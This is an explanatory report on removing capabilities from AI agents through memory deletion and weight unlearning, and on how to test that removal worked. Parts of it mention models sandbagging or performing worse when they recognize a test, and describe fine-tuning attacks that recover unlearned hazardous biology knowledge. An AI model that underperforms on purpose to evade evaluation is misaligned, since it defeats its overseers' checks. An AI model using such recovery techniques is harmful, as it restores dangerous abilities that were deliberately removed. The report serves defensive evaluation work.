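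Suppose the firm deletes every memory entry about the tax agent's old rounding rule, but the model learned the rule from years of returns. The agent applies the rule to the next return and saves a summary that includes how it rounded, which puts the rule back in memory. *OBLIVION*'s erasure of leftover material would not prevent this, because the new entry comes from the weights, not from a copy that the firm overlooked.

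Wang and colleagues' method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, changes both places in order:

1. It adds the target memories to a blocklist so that the agent can no longer retrieve them.
2. It follows a graph from those memories to the summaries, reflections and other records made from them. It removes records with no other source and keeps those that retained memories also support.
3. It deletes the target memories and their search entries.
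4. It updates the model's weights to make its answers on the forget set uninformative.

Cleaning memory first prevents the agent from retrieving the target while its weights are changing. In the formal definition, the second step removes every record made from a deleted memory, but in the description of the procedure, it keeps records that also draw on other memories. Keeping a summary that combines the old rounding rule with facts about a client could preserve the rule unless someone rewrites the summary.

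The last step minimizes

L = L_retain + λ · T² · KL(p ‖ p_random)

The retain term is the usual training loss on examples to keep. The second term measures how far the model's predictions on the forget questions, p, are from those of an untrained network with random weights, p_random. T is a temperature that flattens both sets of predictions, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. This is meant to make the model unsure of those answers, whereas gradient ascent can make it confidently wrong.

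Wang and colleagues tested the method on an 8-billion-parameter medical model with 2,000 memory entries. The table shows results from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, with 100 questions to forget. The last column gives the result of a membership inference test, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the method changed | Accuracy on forgotten questions | Accuracy on other questions | Membership test |
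|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

Changing the weights produced nearly all of the drop in accuracy. Adding the memory deletion lowered accuracy by another 1.3 points, which is within the variation between runs, though it also brought the membership result closer to chance. The deletion did work on the memory side, where accuracy on forgotten questions fell from 78% to 14% and accuracy on retained questions barely changed. It added little to the total drop because the model could answer most of the questions without its memory.

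The table has no baseline that never had the information, so an accuracy of 73% isn't necessarily a failure. A separate experiment rebuilt the memory from only the retained records and reached 72.0%, close to the full method's 71.3%. This comparison is unreliable evidence that the weight update was unnecessary, because the paper reports identical figures for the full method with two different sizes of forget set.

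These results are stronger evidence for cleaning both places than for how common backflow is. The main experiments compare scores before and after removal, and don't count how often deleted information reappears in memory. The direct evidence of backflow is one diagnostic case study. In another test, retrieval of the target fell from 100% to zero after a deletion and stayed there, but only over the next two steps.

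### How far the findings apply to procedures

All of these experiments removed facts, such as where Stephen King was born or the answer to an exam question. An agent can recover a fact by copying one line from a search result, but it can recover a procedure only if it finds the steps and can carry them out.

Ununlearning should therefore work best when a model has lost the steps but kept the skills they require. The SkillsBench agents had not been through unlearning, but their results show that written procedures can supply something a model lacks. If unlearning has also ruined the model's multi-step reasoning, as happened with some forget sets on GSM8K, a skill file will help much less, and the agent would probably be useless for other tasks too.

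Whether tools can restore a procedure depends on where else it exists. An agent with web access could find general instructions for preparing a tax return, but it could find the firm's own rounding rule only if a document it can access contains that rule. Recovery through tools is therefore a bigger problem for published hazardous knowledge than for a private procedure.

Training an agent not to seek a procedure would probably be harder than training it not to seek a fact. Chen and colleagues' judge could check each record for a reference answer, but a procedure can appear in many forms, and an agent can assemble it from searches that each look like ordinary work. Penalizing those searches could make the agent worse at bookkeeping, while ignoring them would let it rebuild the procedure.

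Backflow may also be more common for procedures than for facts. An agent will usually save a fact only when it comes up in a task, but an agent that follows a procedure leaves traces of it in every transcript and finished document. If the agent also turns its work records into new skills, it could eventually recreate the deleted skill file from what its weights still hold. The tax firm would have to change the weights as well as clear memory, or keep clearing memory for as long as it uses the model.

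## How to test that a capability is gone

After a deletion or an unlearning run, an operator might claim that the file or the weights changed, that the agent failed a set of tests, or that the agent cannot do the task. It is easy to mistake evidence of one claim for evidence of another.

An administrator can show that a skill file is gone by checking every directory the harness reads, and a developer can show that the weights changed by comparing the model files from before and after. Neither check involves running the agent, so neither is evidence about its abilities. Confirming that every copy is gone is sometimes enough, however, such as when a firm has promised a client that it will delete a document.

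To show that the agent failed the tests, the operator needs records of scored runs. These should include runs from before the removal, because an agent that always failed hasn't lost anything. The claim that the agent cannot do the task covers every prompt, tool and attempt that anyone might try, so no finite set of tests can prove it. The operator can only make it more credible, by testing hard and showing that the agent does no better than one that never had the capability.

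### Setting up the test

Suppose the tax agent's supplier says that it has removed the agent's ability to prepare tax returns. The firm could check this as follows:

1. **Choose the tasks.** The target tasks are returns of several kinds. The neighboring tasks, such as payroll and customs duties, are ones the agent should still do well. The firm decides in advance which scores count as a pass.
2. **Run the agent before and after the removal.** The tasks, harness and settings stay the same, so that nothing else can explain a change.
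3. **Run a never-had reference.** For a deleted skill, this agent must also lack any memory or transcripts from using the skill. For unlearning, the firm may have to settle for the nearest available substitute.
4. **Vary the prompts and tools.** The firm rewords requests, supplies general instructions, and adds web search or a way to run code.
5. **Allow repeated attempts.** Someone who wants a tax return can ask more than once.
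6. **Retest after updates.** New training, a restored backup or a rebuilt search index can bring the ability back.

The best result across prompts and tools matters more than the average. Lin and colleagues define an agent's recoverability this way:

recoverability = highest value, over all permitted conditions and strategies, of the average recovery score

If the agent completes 2% of returns alone, 3% with its memory and 40% with web search, its recoverability is at least 40%, even though the three scores average 15%. The definition of success also limits how much the agent's other work may suffer, so an agent that refuses everything doesn't pass. The highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high, so the firm should rerun the best condition on new returns before relying on the figure.

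A determined tester can also produce false alarms. Xu and colleagues note that some recovery techniques can make a model output text it never learned, so testers need to try the same techniques on material that was never in the training data. A tester who fine-tunes the agent must also fine-tune the reference in the same way, because the fine-tuning itself might have taught the agent to prepare returns.

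### Six kinds of evidence and a pass condition

Xu and colleagues' September 2026 survey sorts the evidence for a removal into six dimensions:

- **Efficacy:** how little influence the target still has.
- **Specificity:** how little else has changed, especially in closely related material.
- **Utility:** how well the system still does its permitted work.
- **Robustness:** whether the removal withstands attempts at recovery.
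- **Persistence:** whether it lasts through later updates and use.
- **Completeness:** whether the tests covered every relevant place and route.

The survey also gives a pass condition, which applies once the operator has completed the tests and inspections:

V(p, a, h) ≤ ε(p), Q(h) ≥ η and D(h) ≤ κ, for every p, a and h

V measures how much of the target remains. It depends on the path p by which the target could return, the access or attack condition a, and the time h since the removal. Q measures performance on permitted work, and D measures unwanted change elsewhere. Testers set the thresholds ε, η and κ in advance.

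For the tax agent, the paths might be the model's own knowledge, its memory and web search. Testing each path under two conditions (ordinary requests and determined elicitation) and on two dates (the day of the removal and the day after the next model update) gives 12 values for V. The removal fails if any value is above its threshold. A sensible threshold is the never-had reference's score plus a small margin, rather than zero.

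If a path hasn't been tested, the operator can't support the claim that the capability is gone, and dropping that path from the request doesn't fix this. Xu and colleagues suggest reporting the share of listed paths that were tested and the share that passed. If the firm lists four equally important paths, tests three and finds that two pass, the shares are 75% and 50%. But these figures depend on the list, and someone who forgot to include the backups could report 100% for both.

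Published experiments fall well short of this standard. Xu and colleagues found that studies commonly test efficacy and utility but rarely test persistence or completeness. They gave ToolDelete only partial credit for persistence, because its tests of successive removals didn't track the earlier tools separately. They gave the experiment that cleaned both memory and weights no credit for persistence, because it didn't retest after a later change to the system. These ratings are the survey team's own judgments, and no independent raters checked them.

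### What a run of failures can establish

If an agent has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the probability of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If an agent fails all 60 independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 4.9% per attempt. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 trials without a success. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same results.

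An agent with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. At 4.9% per attempt, the chance is over 99%. Sixty failures therefore can't rule out an agent that would almost certainly succeed at least once for someone who tries 100 times and can recognize a correct result.

The trials also have to be independent. If the firm gives the agent five returns and lets it try each one 12 times, the test has 60 runs, but attempts on the same return may all fail for the same reason. If they always do, the test has only five independent trials, and the bound is 45%.

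Ordinary benchmarks use too few attempts to find rare successes on a particular task. Terminal-Bench 2.0, one of the benchmarks covered in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), gives each agent five attempts per task. An agent with a 1% chance of success on each attempt would have only about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) uses 20 attempts on each of 507 business tasks, which raises that chance to about 18% per task.

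The calculation is different when the never-had reference sometimes succeeds. Suppose the tax agent and the reference each complete about 60% of returns. With 100 runs of each, the difference between their success rates has a margin of error of nearly 14 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 740 runs of each. Showing that a deletion removed everything the file contributed can therefore take more testing than showing that an agent almost never succeeds.

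These bounds apply only to tasks like those in the test and to the elicitation methods the tester tried. An agent that fails 299 times with ordinary prompts might still succeed with better tools or further training.

### How much elicitation changes the score

Elicitation means deliberately trying to get the best performance a system can give. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, calls for elicitation that matches what a motivated bad actor could achieve by fine-tuning, prompting or using more computation. It cites work in which techniques including tools and step-by-step reasoning raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to 20 times.

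The harness alone can greatly change a model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes tests on unfamiliar puzzle games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games in the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long. The same model scored 38.3% when the harness kept the reasoning and summarized the old messages.

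OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its models, but ARC Prize, which organizes the benchmark, later found a similar effect with a newer model. In its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model's best score was 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in one that preserved the model's reasoning. At a low reasoning setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The 62.7% run cost about $26,000 and the 99.9% run about $19,000, so a more expensive test doesn't necessarily reveal more ability.

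If an operator tests an agent only in a poor harness, the agent may fail because of the harness, and the operator could easily conclude that the removal worked. The capability would then seem to return when the harness is upgraded.

Fine-tuning can reveal abilities that prompts miss. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight unlearning methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks that changed only the prompt and six that changed the model's weights or activations. The table shows some of the scores on WMDP's biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%.

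| Model | No recovery attempt | Best prompt method | Best method that changed the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Representation Rerouting ranked best on a measure that combined forgetting with performance on other tasks. Prompt tests alone would have supported that ranking, because the best prompt method raised the model's score on the removed capability by only 2 points. But changing the model itself brought the score to within 4 points of the original. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) resisted such changes much better, but it left the model hardly able to write fluent text. The model scored about 1.2 out of 10 on a test of longer answers, compared with 7.8 for the original.

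Fine-tuning recovered at least as much of the removed capability as the best prompt method on 64 of the 65 model versions that Che and colleagues tested. It also matched or beat a private prompt method from the UK AI Security Institute on 60 of the 65. A fine-tuning test can therefore give a cautious estimate of what future prompts might recover, even for a model whose users can't change its weights. The training used at most 128 examples, which is probably too few to teach the subject from scratch. But every version came from the same Llama model, so the pattern may not hold for others.

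Other techniques sometimes recover more of a suppressed ability than fine-tuning does. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compares models with abilities suppressed in different ways. In one of these models, five worked examples in the prompt recovered about twice as much as full fine-tuning. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation in how well their 11 methods worked. This suggests that a tester would learn more from a few very different techniques than from many similar ones.

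Developers have begun using such tests before releasing open-weight models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, an existing OpenAI model, and this result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such testing should be required, because anyone can modify a published model.

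Testing has no obvious stopping point. According to the Google DeepMind paper, there is always some further way to improve performance, and the right amount of effort is an open question. A reasonable rule is to try the methods available to the people the operator is worried about. The accounting firm might only need to try what its own staff could do with the agent's tools, whereas a developer publishing weights should also try fine-tuning. A model may also perform worse when it recognizes a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

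### What a test costs

Published costs of running agents give a rough estimate of what testing would cost. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, or $1.84 per run. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a set of construction-finance tasks, is closer to the tax agent's work. Running its 40 tasks five times each would cost about $57 at the list price of Claude Opus 4.8, or $0.29 per run.

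Long tasks are far more expensive. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026) puts the cost of running GPT-6 Astra on its 77 tasks at about $30,581, or nearly $400 per task. *AutoformBench* (2026), in which agents translate advanced mathematics into a form that a computer can check, reports a cost of $125,606 for 3,069 runs.

The average cost per run can understate the cost of testing, because an agent that has lost the capability will mostly fail, and failed runs can cost more. In AutoformBench, failed runs cost about $57 on average and successful ones about $28, so the table uses the cost of a failed run for that benchmark. The table's last column assumes 299 runs for each of the tax agent's 12 combinations of path, condition and date.

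| Based on costs in | Cost per run | 60 runs | 299 runs | 3,588 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAgentBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.29 | $17 | $85 | $1,000 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $110 | $550 | $6,600 |
| AutoformBench, failed runs | $57 | $3,400 | $17,000 | $204,000 |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-6 Astra | $397 | $24,000 | $119,000 | $1.4 million |

These figures don't include tests on neighboring tasks, the reference that never had the capability, or any fine-tuning. For a broad check of other abilities, *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. In a small test, human labor may cost more than all the runs. The accounting firm can save some of that labor by reusing old returns with known answers, whereas specialists had to write the WMDP questions.

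An operator can save money by trying the strongest elicitation first. If the agent still completes 60% of returns, a few runs will show that, and the operator can stop testing. Cutting every run short also saves money, but it is riskier because it can make an ability look absent when the agent only needed more time. In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0, the first hour accounted for 18% of the spending and 58% of the solved tasks, so a one-hour limit would have missed 42% of the successes.

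### Whether probes or proofs can replace behavioral tests

A probe is a small classifier trained to detect particular information in a model's activations. It can sometimes find traces that don't appear in the model's answers. But a positive result doesn't show that the agent can use the information, and the probe may have learned the answer from its own training examples. A negative result may only mean that the probe was applied to the wrong layer or trained to detect the wrong pattern. Probes are better for deciding where to test more thoroughly than for concluding that a capability is gone.

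Formal guarantees, which Yoon and colleagues' strict definition of unlearning requires, are stronger but answer a narrower question. They only compare the unlearned model with a retrained one. A common approximate version implies that

P(unlearned model succeeds) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model succeeds) + δ

where small values of ε and δ mean that the two models are hard to tell apart. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, if the retrained model succeeds on 1% of attempts, the unlearned model can succeed on at most about 1.1%. If the retrained model succeeds on 60%, the limit is about 66%.

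The guarantee limits how much the forget set still contributes, but not what the model can do. Someone still has to test the retrained model, which often doesn't exist, or bound its ability another way. RMU and NPO have no such guarantee.

A proof that data was removed from a model's weights doesn't cover an agent's memory, files or search tools. Xu and colleagues point out that separate guarantees for different components may rest on incompatible assumptions, so an operator can't simply combine them. If a person only wants their data removed from the weights, a valid proof could largely replace behavioral tests. But to show that an agent can no longer do a task, the operator also needs behavioral tests.

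### Skills that depend on a secret

If an ability depends on information that the agent cannot regenerate, neither method needs a behavioral test to confirm that the ability is gone. Suppose a skill file lets a tax agent submit returns through a filing service, which requires a random 128-bit access key stored in the file. There are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible keys. If no copy remains within the agent's reach and the key was never in the training data, the agent's chance of guessing it is far too small for any test to measure.

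The argument fails if the secret has only a few possible values. An agent has a good chance of guessing a firm's rounding rule, and 100 guesses at a four-digit code have about a 1% chance of including the right one. The argument also fails if the agent can work the secret out from other records, such as a private price list from old invoices. It fails, too, if another key or route would do the same job.

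The hardest condition to meet is that no copy remains. Xu and colleagues describe an audit in which researchers planted made-up secrets in 50 conversation histories stored in agents' memories. When the researchers deleted only the original records, the highest leakage score was still 0.20 with one model and 0.22 with another, because the agents' summaries also held the secrets. Rewriting the summaries roughly halved these scores. Deleting everything, or replacing the secrets with markers, brought them to zero in the tests.

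If the capability depends on a credential, the operator can avoid most of the search for copies by revoking the key, and then only has to check that the service rejects it. Secret data can't be revoked, so the operator has to find every copy. Searching for exact text works better for keys and customer numbers than for written procedures, because a key or number is useless if it is paraphrased, but the search could still miss an encoded copy.

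The operator should still test neighboring tasks, because other skills may have used the same key. If the secret got into the training data, the developer can't find it by searching the weights. Replacing a leaked key is much easier than unlearning it, but a leaked customer list can't be replaced, so the developer would have to test how much of it the model can still reproduce.
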